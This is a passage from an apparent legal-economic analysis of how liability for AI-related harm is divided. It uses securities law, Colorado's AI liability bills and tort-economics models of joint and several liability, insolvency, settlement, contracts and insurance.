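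The court in *Spencer* also suggested, without needing to decide, that Pennsylvania's statute applies only when the victim's own negligence is at issue, according to Koch, Beitz and Becker (2021), in *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation*. Under that reading, the old rule of full joint liability would still apply when the victim is blameless. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2021) records that the Chamber asked for the full court to rehear the case and that the court declined. A trial judge later relied on the suggestion in a shooting case, according to JD Supra.

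If the suggestion were right, a patient who missed one appointment could go from full protection against a hospital's insolvency to very little. Michigan's malpractice statute makes the same change less severe through reallocation.

### Section 11 and the duty to check

Securities law has dealt with people who fail to catch others' errors for much longer than AI law. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Managers write most of it, auditors certify the accounts, and directors and underwriters are supposed to make sure it is true. If it contains a materially false statement, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue nearly everyone involved.

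The company is liable almost automatically. The others can escape liability by proving a due diligence defence. For a passage that no expert certified, a director must show that they made a reasonable investigation and reasonably believed the statement was true. For a passage that an expert certified, such as audited accounts, a director who is not that expert need not have investigated and must show only that they had no reasonable ground to doubt it. The auditor is liable only for the part it certified, but must have investigated that part to use the defence.

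A federal court in New York applied these standards in 1968 in *Escott v. BarChris*, a case about a builder of bowling alleys. One director had joined the board shortly before the offering and had relied on what his new colleagues told him. He was liable for errors in the unaudited parts but not for those in the audited figures, which he had no reason to distrust. The auditor, Peat Marwick, failed to establish its defence because the accountant it sent to look for recent changes in the company's position had questioned management and accepted the answers without verifying them.

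A hospital doctor faces much the same choice between relying on an AI reading and investigating it. If courts treated the reading like an expert's certificate, the doctor could accept it unless something looked wrong. If they treated it like an ordinary passage in a registration statement, the doctor would have to examine the scan properly every time. Section 11 lets a director rely on the auditor partly because the auditor has agreed in writing to be named and can be sued for its own part. By the same reasoning, a doctor should be able to rely on a tool only to the extent that its developer takes responsibility for its output about a patient. Developers who label every output as unverified want doctors to rely on the tool but don't take that responsibility themselves.

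Defendants who fail the defence are jointly and severally liable, except that since 1995 outside directors, who sit on the board but do not work for the company, have generally owed only a share of the loss if they were merely careless. This exception does not cover auditors, so an auditor who fails to investigate properly still owes the full loss caused by the part it certified. Underwriters are also jointly liable, normally up to the value of the securities they underwrote.

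### Knowledge as the threshold

The exception came from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed over President Clinton's veto. Its rules on dividing losses (15 U.S.C. § 78u-4(f)) cover outside directors under section 11 and all defendants in private suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, where most securities fraud claims arise. The coverage of Exchange Act suits matters most for auditors.

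The jury must assign a percentage of responsibility to everyone who contributed to the loss, including those who have settled. It must also decide whether each defendant knowingly broke the law. A defendant who did so owes the whole judgment, while the others initially owe only their shares. Knowledge means actual knowledge, for example that a statement was false, and the Act expressly excludes recklessness.

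Under section 11, careless outside directors pay only a share of the damages, while dishonest ones are liable for the full amount. In fraud suits under the 1934 Act, ordinary carelessness is not enough for liability, so the defendants who pay only a share are mostly reckless ones, such as an auditor who ignored obvious signs of fraud.

If a defendant cannot pay, the investor has six months after the final judgment to ask the court to charge the uncollectible share to other defendants. Any knowing violator must cover it first. If the share still can't be collected, the defendants who owe only shares must contribute in proportion to their responsibility, but none has to add more than 50% of its own share. If the investor's net worth is below $200,000 and the damages exceed 10% of that net worth, however, the other defendants are jointly and severally liable for the entire uncollectible share.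 A defendant who pays extra can recover the money from the defendant who should have paid it, if that defendant later has the funds.

Nobody has enacted these rules for medical negligence, but they can be applied to the scan example. The hospital can pay $100,000 of its $600,000, which leaves $500,000 uncollectible. The developer's own share is $300,000, so it can be made to add at most $150,000. (If the developer's part is calculated as 30 per cent of the shortfall, it also comes to $150,000, so the cap makes no difference.) The developer pays $450,000 in total, and the patient receives $550,000.

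| Rule, when the hospital has only $100,000 | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability only at 60% or more | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| 1995 Act, ordinary case | $450,000 | $550,000 |
| 1995 Act, patient with a net worth under $200,000 | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| 1995 Act, developer with actual knowledge | $800,000 | $900,000 |

The ordinary rule gives the patient $225,000 less than reallocation under the model text quoted in Michigan and Minnesota, which has no cap. Its advantage is that it protects a defendant with very little fault. If the hospital has 99% of the fault, the developer 1% and the patient none, full joint liability costs the developer $900,000. Under the 1995 Act, the developer would owe $10,000 and could have to pay another $5,000. The patient would receive $115,000 of a $1,000,000 loss, so the cap protects the developer by leaving the patient with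 nearly all of the shortfall that several liability would leave.

The rule for poorer investors makes liability jump at a set level of the victim's wealth rather than the defendant's fault. In the scan example, a patient worth $199,000 would receive $900,000 and one worth $201,000 would receive $550,000 for the same injury. It is sensible to protect people with few savings, who can least afford to absorb someone else's insolvency. But a badly injured patient may need the money for years of care whatever their wealth, and a fixed limit written for lost investments seems crude when applied to them. A sliding scale would also protect poorer victims, without the sudden drop in compensation.

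### How far an auditor resembles an AI overseer

Auditors and AI overseers both check work that they did not produce. Neither can redo all of it, so their liability depends on how carefully they checked as well as on whether they missed something. If either fails, a single error can reach people who had no way to find it, such as investors who cannot inspect a company's ledgers or patients who cannot test a scan tool. The checker is also an obvious target for lawsuits because it often survives when the business it checked fails.

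The resemblance is weaker in the time and powers each checker has. An auditor is an outside firm that has weeks to work and can demand documents, question the people who prepared the figures, and refuse to sign. A doctor with 30 seconds per scan can do little of this. The tool may provide no usable explanation of its output, and the doctor's employer sets the pace. Holding the doctor to an auditor's standard would be unfair unless the hospital provided an auditor's time and powers, which is a reason to place the liability on the hospital.

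When a fraud comes to light, the company that produced the false figures is often bankrupt while its auditor is solvent, so the 1995 cap mainly protects the auditor. In the scan example, the cap would instead protect the AI company, because the hospital cannot pay. A legislator who borrowed the cap to encourage careful human oversight might find that it mostly limited what AI companies had to pay.

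The most important difference concerns knowledge. Managers who falsify accounts know that the accounts are false. A developer usually knows that its tool misses, say, 4 tumours in every 100, but not that it has missed this one. If full liability depended on actual knowledge of the particular error, developers would almost never be fully liable. To be useful for AI, the threshold would have to depend on whether the developer knew of a specific defect and kept selling the tool without fixing it or telling hospitals. That version would make developers fully liable for concealing defects, but not for every misreading. However, it might also discourage them from looking for defects, unless the law treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The 1995 Act largely avoids doing so because it excludes recklessness.

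Congress chose the securities rule because it was worried about lawsuits that forced solvent firms with minor roles to settle. Researchers have since studied whether auditors became less careful.

### Colorado's attempt at joint liability

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in matters such as hiring, lending and housing. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to revise it first and put it on the agenda of a special session on the state budget that opened on 21 August 2025.

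Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's main author, proposed replacing it with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025). The bill would have replaced the duty of care with disclosure requirements and a strong liability rule. Colorado normally holds each defendant liable only for its own share, but the bill would have made a developer and a deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law that the deployer's use of the system had "facilitated". The developer could have avoided this liability by proving that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent that misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically disallowed it in its disclosures.

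After committee changes, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) expressly covered scores and rankings that a human reviewer considers when making a decision, so having a human reviewer did not exempt a system. The information only had to be "a contributing factor", which is about the lowest threshold for coverage a bill could set.

On Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez moved an amendment that replaced the misuse defence. Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) gives the full text. When a deployer was liable for a violation that the system had facilitated, the developer would be jointly and severally liable with it if all of these were true:

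- The deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose.
- It had used it in a manner that the developer intended or reasonably anticipated.
- The output had not been materially altered by data that the deployer provided and that involved its "independent judgment or discretion".

A company that paid more than its share would have a right of contribution, and the jury or judge would set the two percentages of fault for that purpose.

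*Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*, a contemporary report from the Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance, joins the conditions with "or", so that any one would have been enough. The official text uses "and", which requires all of them. The difference is large because, under the reported version, a developer would have been liable whenever a customer used its product for the advertised purpose, even in a strange way.

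The condition about independent judgment applies only to judgment that is entered into the system as data and changes the output. An employer would have freed the developer from joint liability by entering its own interview ratings and so changing an applicant's score, but not by having a recruiter think carefully about the finished score. Human oversight in the usual sense, where a person reviews the system's output, had no effect on the developer's joint liability unless it prevented the violation altogether.

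The amendment also removed a protection for careful developers. Suppose a vendor's contract prohibits employers from rejecting people on the score alone, but the vendor knows that many do it anyway. The bill as introduced would have protected the vendor if it had also taken all reasonable steps to enforce the prohibition. Under the amendment, rejecting people on the score alone was a use the vendor reasonably anticipated, and efforts to stop it no longer protected the vendor.

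### The arguments and the collapse

Rodriguez told the committee that deployers accused of discrimination may not know everything about the system they bought, and that without joint liability people would sue the deployer over a bias that came from the developer. He asked Adams Price, board chair of the Colorado Technology Association, whether a developer should be liable if its product caused harm when used as intended and without modification. "Someone should have liability," Price replied. "I don't think both should have liability." He said a developer has no relationship with the consumer and cannot see what happens to them.

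Rachel Beck of the Colorado Chamber Foundation argued that each company wanted to be responsible for what it controlled. Customers customise a system in ways its developer does not control, but they do not control its basic design. The business coalition added that developers lack the customer data needed to tell whether a hiring decision was discriminatory, and that employers might hand discriminatory decisions over to software vendors.

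Beck's point about control is stronger, and it is really an argument for dividing liability into shares. Price's answer is harder to defend. If only one of the two companies should be liable, somebody has to work out which one, and a rejected applicant has less evidence than either company. The worry about employers handing over their decisions is weak too, because an employer would still have been liable for the entire loss.

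The amendment has no defence for a developer that proves it did nothing wrong, although Rodriguez said on the Senate floor that such a developer could avoid joint liability. A blameless developer that met all the conditions for joint liability would have had to pay the victim and then seek contribution from the deployer.

Groups representing consumers, workers, older people and disabled people were the bill's main supporters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists AARP, the ACLU of Colorado, Consumer Reports and the state's labour federation among those who testified for it before the amendment. Most business witnesses asked for changes but did not oppose it outright. The state government was also uneasy because it buys AI systems. Amy Bhikha, the chief data officer of its technology office, warned of "substantial legal liability" for the state if vendors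 misused a system.

The amendment passed on Sunday evening, but Rodriguez himself asked the Senate to reverse it that night so that he could keep negotiating, and all 35 senators voted to do so. By Monday morning the compromise was failing anyway, mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Rodriguez then replaced the whole bill with one that only delayed the 2024 law until 30 June 2026.

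Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the proposal would have made Colorado the only state with such a liability system (The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* quotes both sides). Her claim is fair if she meant a system that holds a developer jointly liable even if it was not careless, but less fair if she meant joint liability in general, which seven states still apply to all wrongdoers. Brianna Titone, the bill's House sponsor, took her name off it in protest and said that tech companies had called liability a "non-starter". In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon cites a count of roughly 150 lobbyists hired to shape Rodriguez's bill.

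### What Colorado enacted instead

A working group appointed by the governor spent the following months on a compromise. The Senate passed the resulting bill, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. It replaces the 2024 law and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Liz Peetz of Comcast, who took part in the negotiations, said that liability had been the hardest part to settle (The Sum & Substance, *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups*, 2026).

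The Act's threshold is whether a system "materially influenced" a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to things like work, credit, housing or health care. The system's output must have been more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must have affected the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision was made. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

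The part about trivial factors is close to Lord Reid's test in the foundry case. The requirement of an effect on the outcome resembles the but-for test, but the list of examples suggests a broader reading. If a recruiter would have rejected an applicant even without the low score, the score didn't change the outcome. Yet scoring is on the list, and the score may have altered how the recruiter decided. Including ranking and constraining is useful in any case, because if a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50, that care doesn't help the other 450. The attorney general may adopt rules with presumptions and examples to clarify the definition.

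"Meaningful human review" also has a strict definition. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, and main factors. Few recruiters who skim an application after seeing a score would qualify, and a doctor with 30 seconds per scan would not.

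Providing such a review does not protect a deployer from liability under the Act, whose liability section never mentions it. The definition matters mainly for a person who has already received an adverse decision and can ask for a human to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give deployers instructions for conducting the review. A court might still use the definition to judge how careful an employer was, which would have some indirect effect on how fault is divided.

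For discrimination claims under existing state law, Colorado's AI law allocates fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". It creates no new joint and several liability. The section's heading reads "no joint and several liability", but the text still allows whatever existing law permits, and courts will have to decide how much that is. The law also creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure rules, though a rejected applicant can still bring an ordinary discrimination claim.

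Comparing fault may be awkward in these cases because some discrimination claims, such as those based on disparate impact, do not require anyone to have been careless or hostile. A jury would then have to compare the fault of two companies whose liability did not depend on it. A European court might face a similar problem when the developer of a defective tool seeks contribution from a hospital.

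A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used the system in a manner that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) advises developers that their own documentation of intended and inappropriate uses will be critical. But careful documentation protects a developer only to a degree, because any one item on the list appears to satisfy the condition. For example, if a vendor's manual requires a full human review but its advertisements promise to eliminate the bottom half of applicants automatically, the vendor has marketed the system for use without that review.

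Since 2025, the section has dropped uses that a developer merely anticipated, so it no longer covers a vendor that knows its customers ignore the manual but does not encourage them to. This is the Act's largest concession to developers, and it applies in the cases where a developer has the best information about failing human oversight.

Finally, the Act voids contract terms that require one company to reimburse or defend the other for damages arising from the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. A vendor therefore cannot use a contract to make an employer with little bargaining power pay the vendor's share. The Act makes an exception for developers that met their documentation duties and whose systems were used in unintended ways, and both companies may still buy insurance.

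None of this changes the scan example. Missing a tumour is not in itself discrimination, and the Act exempts hospitals from most of its duties outside employment, as it does medical devices overseen by the federal Food and Drug Administration. The Act's future is also uncertain. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override the Act, partly because the Act's liability rules pressure developers to alter their models' outputs.

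### One rejected applicant under both versions

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants. The tool unlawfully marks down older people. A recruiter sees a 58-year-old applicant's low score, skims the application and rejects it. The applicant wins $200,000, and the jury puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the developer.

Under the August 2025 amendment, the developer would have been jointly liable because the employer used the tool for its advertised purpose, the developer could reasonably anticipate that recruiters would skim, and the employer supplied no judgments of its own that altered the score. Under the 2026 Act, the developer is liable for its share because the employer used the tool as marketed and the score materially influenced the rejection. If both companies can pay, the developer bears $60,000 either way. The table shows what happens when the employer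 can pay only $40,000, assuming that the 2026 Act makes liability purely several.

| What the employer did | Developer pays, 2025 amendment | Applicant receives | Developer pays, 2026 Act | Applicant receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter skimmed and agreed with the score | $160,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer rejected low scorers automatically, which the contract prohibited but the developer anticipated | $160,000 | $200,000 | Nothing | $40,000 |
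| Employer added its own interview ratings, which materially altered the score; jury splits fault 85 to 15 | At most $30,000 | At most $70,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |

The two versions nearly agree in the last row. The amendment would have spared the developer joint liability, but not any liability of its own. To hold the developer liable, the applicant would have needed another legal basis, such as the agency theory in *Mobley*. The 2026 Act states directly that developers can be liable for discrimination, a real gain for applicants that the argument over joint liability tends to obscure.

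In the row about automatic rejection, the applicant loses $160,000 because a small employer broke its contract with a vendor, as the vendor had expected. The amendment would have been too harsh on the vendor if the vendor had done everything it could to prevent the breach. The bill as first introduced handled the case better than either later text because it would have excused the vendor only if the vendor had both prohibited automatic rejection and taken all reasonable steps to stop it.

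Suppose that the recruiter reads the application from the beginning, knows the tool's limitations, gives its score some weight and still rejects the applicant unlawfully. Under the 2026 Act, the jury can count the recruiter's independent work for or against the employer when it sets the percentages. If the recruiter had ignored the score, the tool would not have materially influenced the decision and only the employer would be liable. Under the amendment, the recruiter's work would not have counted, because it came after the tool's output and was not data that changed it. As long as the score had facilitated the violation, the developer could have owed the applicant all $200,000, just as if the recruiter had only skimmed the application.

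## How dividing a loss changes the care each party takes

A liability rule also affects what people do before anyone is hurt. A developer that expects to pay $160,000 for each applicant its hiring tool wrongs will probably test the tool more than one that expects to pay $60,000. Economists began modelling accidents with several injurers in detail around 1980. They found that the size of a party's share can affect how careful it is a great deal or hardly at all, depending mainly on whether courts can recognise carelessness and whether everyone can pay.

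### How a share weakens the incentive

In a simplified version of the scan case, a missed tumour costs a blameless patient $100. The developer can test its tool on more kinds of scan, and the hospital can give its doctor more time to read each one. Each precaution costs $10. The table shows the chance that the patient suffers the loss.

| | Hospital careful | Hospital careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 15% | 30% |
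| Developer careless | 30% | 50% |

If the hospital is careful, the developer's testing cuts the expected loss (the chance of harm multiplied by its cost) from $30 to $15. The testing costs $10, so it is worthwhile for society.

Now suppose both companies are strictly liable, and the developer always bears a third of the loss. Testing would cost the developer $10 but only reduce its expected bill from $10 to $5, so it doesn't test. Economists call this dilution of liability. The hospital bears two thirds, which is enough to keep it careful. Precautions and expected harm then total $40, compared with $35 if both companies were careful.

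Joint and several liability does not solve this problem when both companies can pay, because the developer still bears a third after contribution.

A better formula for the shares would not fully solve it either. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, found that workers who share the proceeds of a joint effort will free-ride on each other unless someone runs a pay scheme in which total pay can differ from total proceeds. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, works through the proof. A worker puts in the right effort only if an extra dollar of output brings that worker an extra dollar of pay, and two workers cannot both receive the same dollar. Likewise, the developer and the hospital would each take every worthwhile precaution if each had to pay the full $100, but they would then pay $200 for a $100 loss, and somebody other than the patient would have to receive the other $100.

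Juries do not use fixed shares, so a developer that tests more can expect a smaller percentage of the loss as well as fewer accidents. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) examines what happens when strictly liable companies can reduce their shares by taking more care. In its example, two manufacturers each make one component of a product. Care costs a manufacturer $16 and cuts the chance that its component is defective from two thirds to one third. An accident costs $90.

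| | Accident only if both components fail | Accident if either component fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, neither careful | $40 | $80 |
| Expected loss, one careful | $20 | $70 |
| Expected loss, both careful | $10 | $50 |
| Cheapest arrangement for society | One careful | Neither careful |
| What the manufacturers do | Neither careful | Both careful |

When an accident requires two failures, each manufacturer's care also protects the other, so each would rather the other paid for it. When one failure is enough, each takes care partly to shift more of the blame to the other, and together they spend slightly too much on care.

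The original scan case resembles the left-hand column, because the patient gets treatment if either the tool or the doctor spots the tumour. It would resemble the right-hand column if the hospital required both to flag the tumour before treatment. Dilution is therefore a particular danger where a human check is a real backup.

### The cliff at the standard of care

Negligence changes the calculation because a careful party owes nothing. Suppose courts expect the developer to do the extra testing and the hospital to give its doctor enough time. If the hospital does so and the developer doesn't test, the developer has 100% of the fault. It then faces an expected bill of $30 under either rule of division, so it spends $10 on the testing to avoid that bill.

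A lopsided division would not change this. If both companies were careless, the expected loss would be $50, and a jury might put only 10% of the fault on the developer. The developer would then expect to pay $5 and might prefer not to test. But the hospital would expect to pay $45, which it could avoid by spending $10 on precautions, so it would take them. The developer would then be the only careless party and would bear the entire remaining expected loss of $30.

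In *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, Landes and Posner (1980) used this kind of reasoning to defend the old rule that gave wrongdoers no right of contribution. In *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, Golding (1982) proved that the result holds however the loss is shared, provided that courts have full information and set the standard at the efficient level of care, and that the parties can pay.

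The division matters so little here because the developer's liability drops to zero once it meets the standard of care. Testing removes its liability for all accidents, including those that happen 15% of the time despite the testing. The developer is therefore $20 better off if it tests, although society gains only $5. That margin is large enough that a court can make substantial errors in dividing fault without making it cheaper for the developer to skip the tests.

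Under this arrangement, a patient harmed by two careful companies receives nothing. Strict liability would compensate that patient but weaken each company's incentive to take care. Under the EU's strict product rules, liability also jumps at a threshold, when a tool is just unsafe enough to count as defective.

Several liability loses this advantage if courts divide losses by causal contribution instead of fault. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe two firms that dump waste at the same landfill. If one dumps too much and the other is careful, the careless firm pays only in proportion to its waste, and the victim cannot collect the remainder from anyone. In the scan example, a careless developer charged with a third of the loss would face $10 in liability, exactly what the testing costs. American comparative fault avoids this problem by assigning a careful party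 no share of the loss. The English rule in *Barker*, which divides losses by contribution to risk, could create the same problem.

### When courts misjudge care

The cliff encourages testing only if the developer thinks a court is likely enough to notice its carelessness. If that chance is one in two, skipping the tests has an expected cost of $15, which is still more than testing costs. If the chance is below one in three, the developer saves money by not testing.

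Courts can check records of a developer's tests or of how many scans a hospital required a doctor to read in an hour, but the doctor's attention is harder to establish. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, assume that courts cannot observe the mental effort a person puts into judging an algorithm's advice, so a negligence rule cannot control it. Hospital logs could show that a doctor looked at a scan for 40 seconds, but not whether the doctor was thinking about it. Negligence law should therefore be better at regulating developers' testing and hospitals' staffing than how carefully a person oversees an AI system. This is one reason researchers who model AI supervision pay so much attention to how the parties share a loss.

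Courts can also set the standard in the wrong place. If they don't expect the extra testing, the developer owes nothing whether or not it tests, so it saves $10 by not testing. Changing how the loss is divided can't fix this, because the developer isn't liable for any of it.

Too high a standard has less obvious effects. Suppose courts also require a second round of tests that costs $10 and cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%, reducing the expected loss by only $5. The developer will still run it, because full compliance costs $20, while stopping after the first round costs $25, including $15 in expected liability. The second round costs more than it saves, but it doesn't harm patients.

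If the second round costs $40, the developer will ignore that requirement and accept liability. If the hospital is careful, the developer still does the first round, because it bears the whole loss and can save $15. But if the standard for hospitals is equally unrealistic, courts will find both companies negligent after every accident. Negligence then works like strict liability with the loss divided between them, and a developer that expects to bear a third of the loss stops doing even the first round. The rules for dividing a loss therefore regain much of their importance when courts require more care than either party will take.

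Golding examined two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the court measures care with a random error that the parties cannot predict either. If the errors are not too large, courts can usually adjust the standard to produce the right amount of care under any sharing rule. In the second, the parties know something the court doesn't, such as what they would have to give up to be safer. In Golding's example, a carmaker knows how much fuel efficiency it would lose by making a particular model safer, while a jury hears only competing estimates.

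AI developers have the same advantage over juries, perhaps a larger one. No single standard suits both a developer that can fix a weakness cheaply and one that would have to retrain its model. Golding showed that shares which fall as a party takes more care can improve on fixed shares, because even a company that misses the standard gains by being more careful. For example, if either of two hunters might have hit a bystander and one fired twice as many shots as the other, that hunter would pay two thirds of the loss. Golding warned that badly chosen shares could do worse than no contribution, so the benefit depends on setting shares that follow care.

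### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the hospital has no money. Liability gives it no reason to spend $10 on the doctor's time, so it is careless under either rule. The developer's testing now cuts the chance of harm from 50% to 30%, so the testing is worth $20 to society.

If the developer is strictly liable for only a third of the loss, testing saves it $6.67, less than the $10 that testing costs, so it doesn't test. Under joint and several liability, it must also pay the insolvent hospital's share, so testing saves it the full $20. The hospital's insolvency therefore leads the developer to take more care. Under negligence, the developer would test under either rule, because spending $10 removes an expected bill of $16.67 for its own share or $50 for the whole loss.

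That argument assumes a rich developer. A small developer selling to the same penniless hospital might be able to pay at most $50 in damages. A faulty update is certain to harm several patients, and both companies are strictly liable. Monitoring that costs $10 would catch the fault sooner and reduce the total loss from $150 to $90.

| Rule | Developer pays without monitoring | Developer pays with monitoring, including its cost | Does it monitor? |
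|---|---|---|---|
| Several, one-third share | $50 | $40 | Yes |
| Joint and several | $50 | $60 | No |

Under joint and several liability, the developer loses everything whether or not it limits the damage, so it has no reason to limit it. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a domino effect, in which one party's insolvency makes another act as if it were insolvent too. They find that joint liability produces more care when the second party can pay all the damages, and several liability produces more when that party can pay its own share but not everyone's. If it can't pay even its own share, the two rules have the same effect. They note that the domino effect disappears in a model by the economist Watts, in which one party's chance of insolvency does not depend on the other's finances.

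So neither rule is best in every case. For AI, the distinction suggests that joint liability suits a large model company better than a start-up with one medical product, even if both were equally careless.

Neither rule directly makes the insolvent hospital more careful, but joint liability gives the developer a reason to choose its customers carefully. If the hospital has a 1% chance each year of owing $600,000 on a claim, as in the original scan example, and a 20% chance of being unable to pay any of it, the risk adds $1,200 to the developer's expected annual cost. The developer could charge for that, require proof of insurance, or refuse to sell. Refusing would protect patients from careless use of the tool, but it could also deprive patients at poorer hospitals of its benefits.

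In a 2005 article that Obidzinski and Oytana summarise, Hay and Spier found that a product's user should bear the full liability for harm to others if the user can pay. If the user cannot pay it all, it may be best to make the manufacturer cover the rest. The AI LEAD Act's provision for dismissing deployers from lawsuits would do roughly the opposite.

### When one defendant settles

Most of the calculations so far assume that the victim wins against everyone responsible. In practice, a patient may prove that the tool was defective but fail to prove that the doctor was careless, or the reverse. Kornhauser (2013) points out in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* that joint liability therefore makes a claim more valuable, which affects how much care defendants take.

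In Kornhauser and Revesz's example, a victim with a $100 loss sues two defendants who are equally at fault, and has a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, the claim is worth $50 on average. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100 by winning against either defendant. If the two results are independent, the victim has a 75% chance of at least one win, and the claim is worth $75. If the defendants always win or lose together, the claim is worth $50 under both rules.

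Defendants who are unequally at fault bear unequal shares of the extra $25. A defendant with 25% of the fault expects to pay $31.25, and one with 75% expects to pay $43.75. The less blameworthy defendant bears about 42% of the total because it sometimes loses alone and pays the whole loss. The higher payment may be reasonable if victims usually lose for lack of evidence, as patients suing over AI often might, but it is excessive if the defendants who win are really blameless.

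Settlement also affects how a loss is divided. Suppose the hospital in the original scan example settles with the patient for $200,000. Under a *pro tanto* rule, the court subtracts that sum from the $900,000 award, and the developer can owe $700,000. The hospital is often protected from contribution claims once it has settled, so the developer may be unable to recover the $400,000 it pays beyond its own share. Under an apportioned rule, the court subtracts the hospital's whole $600,000 share. The developer owes $300,000, and the patient loses the $400,000 by which the settlement fell short of the hospital's share. Some courts hold hearings on whether a settlement was made in good faith, to protect defendants who did not settle.

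Kornhauser and Revesz find that when legal costs are high enough for both defendants to settle, the *pro tanto* rule leads them to pay the same amount, whatever their shares of fault. If each defendant has a 50% chance of losing and $10 in legal costs, each pays $40 on a $100 claim. A developer could halve its share of the blame through better testing and still pay the same amount, unless the testing also made it less likely to lose. Rauterberg and Sanga (2015), in *Fair Settlements in Multidefendant Torts*, also conclude that under this rule, the most common one, a defendant's expected payment is unrelated to the harm it caused. Dividing fault precisely therefore gives the parties little incentive to take more care if they settle before a jury can set the percentages.

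Uncertain trial outcomes also change who bears the loss when a defendant is insolvent. In the equal-fault example, if one defendant has only $40, the value of the claim falls from $75 to $60, while the solvent defendant's expected payment rises only from $37.50 to $40. The victim absorbs most of the shortfall, mainly because a victim who wins only against the insolvent defendant can't collect from the solvent one. Joint and several liability therefore protects patients from insolvency less than it would if every defendant were certain to lose at trial.

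### Whether contracts undo the rule

Developers and hospitals can bargain with each other before an accident, which victims usually can't do. In the strict liability example, the developer refused to spend $10 on testing because most of the benefit went to the hospital. The hospital could pay the developer $7 to do the tests, which would leave the developer $2 ahead and the hospital $3 ahead. The original division of the loss would then no longer determine how much testing took place.

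This works only if the hospital knows which tests are worthwhile and checks that the developer ran them. Guttel and Leshem assume that such contracts are impossible or too costly, and actual AI contracts suggest that they are at least uncommon.

Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* analyses figures from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. In TermScout's sample, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of vendors of online software generally, so such caps are normal for software. Only 38% of the AI vendors capped the customer's liability, and a third agreed to cover claims that the product infringed someone else's intellectual property. The two groups differed more in their promises about performance, as 17% of the AI contracts guaranteed that the product would match its documentation, against 42% of the wider group.

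According to the law firm Honigman, most AI vendor agreements cap total liability, including promises to reimburse the customer, at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a hospital that pays $100,000 a year could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor.

Such a cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract, but it can reduce what the developer pays under joint liability. If the patient collects $900,000 from the hospital, the hospital would ordinarily claim $300,000 from the developer. If the cap covers that claim, which depends on its wording and on local law, the hospital recovers only $100,000 and bears the other $800,000. Under several liability, the patient would have collected $300,000 from the developer directly. Joint liability, which developers fear more, could therefore cost this developer $200,000 less. The developer loses that saving if the patient collects the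 full $900,000 from it first, since it might then recover only $600,000 from the hospital, whose own liability is uncapped.

An article in the National Law Review suggests that customers ask vendors for reimbursement for biased or inaccurate outputs. According to the article, some vendors will refuse but may then agree to help detect errors or keep a human in the loop. That could help patients if the vendor gives the doctor real support instead of just gaining someone to blame. Colorado limits such bargaining by banning terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

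### What insurers will cover

Liability matters little to a hospital or a small developer that cannot pay damages, but insurance can provide the money. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. Jones Day (2026) notes that insurers can choose whether to use the form, but that the industry relies heavily on the organisation's wording. The insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "absolute".

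*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and that insurers selling state-approved policies offered no replacement cover. That count does not show what proportion of businesses has lost cover. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that it might not become clear how widely the exclusions were used until businesses renewed their policies.

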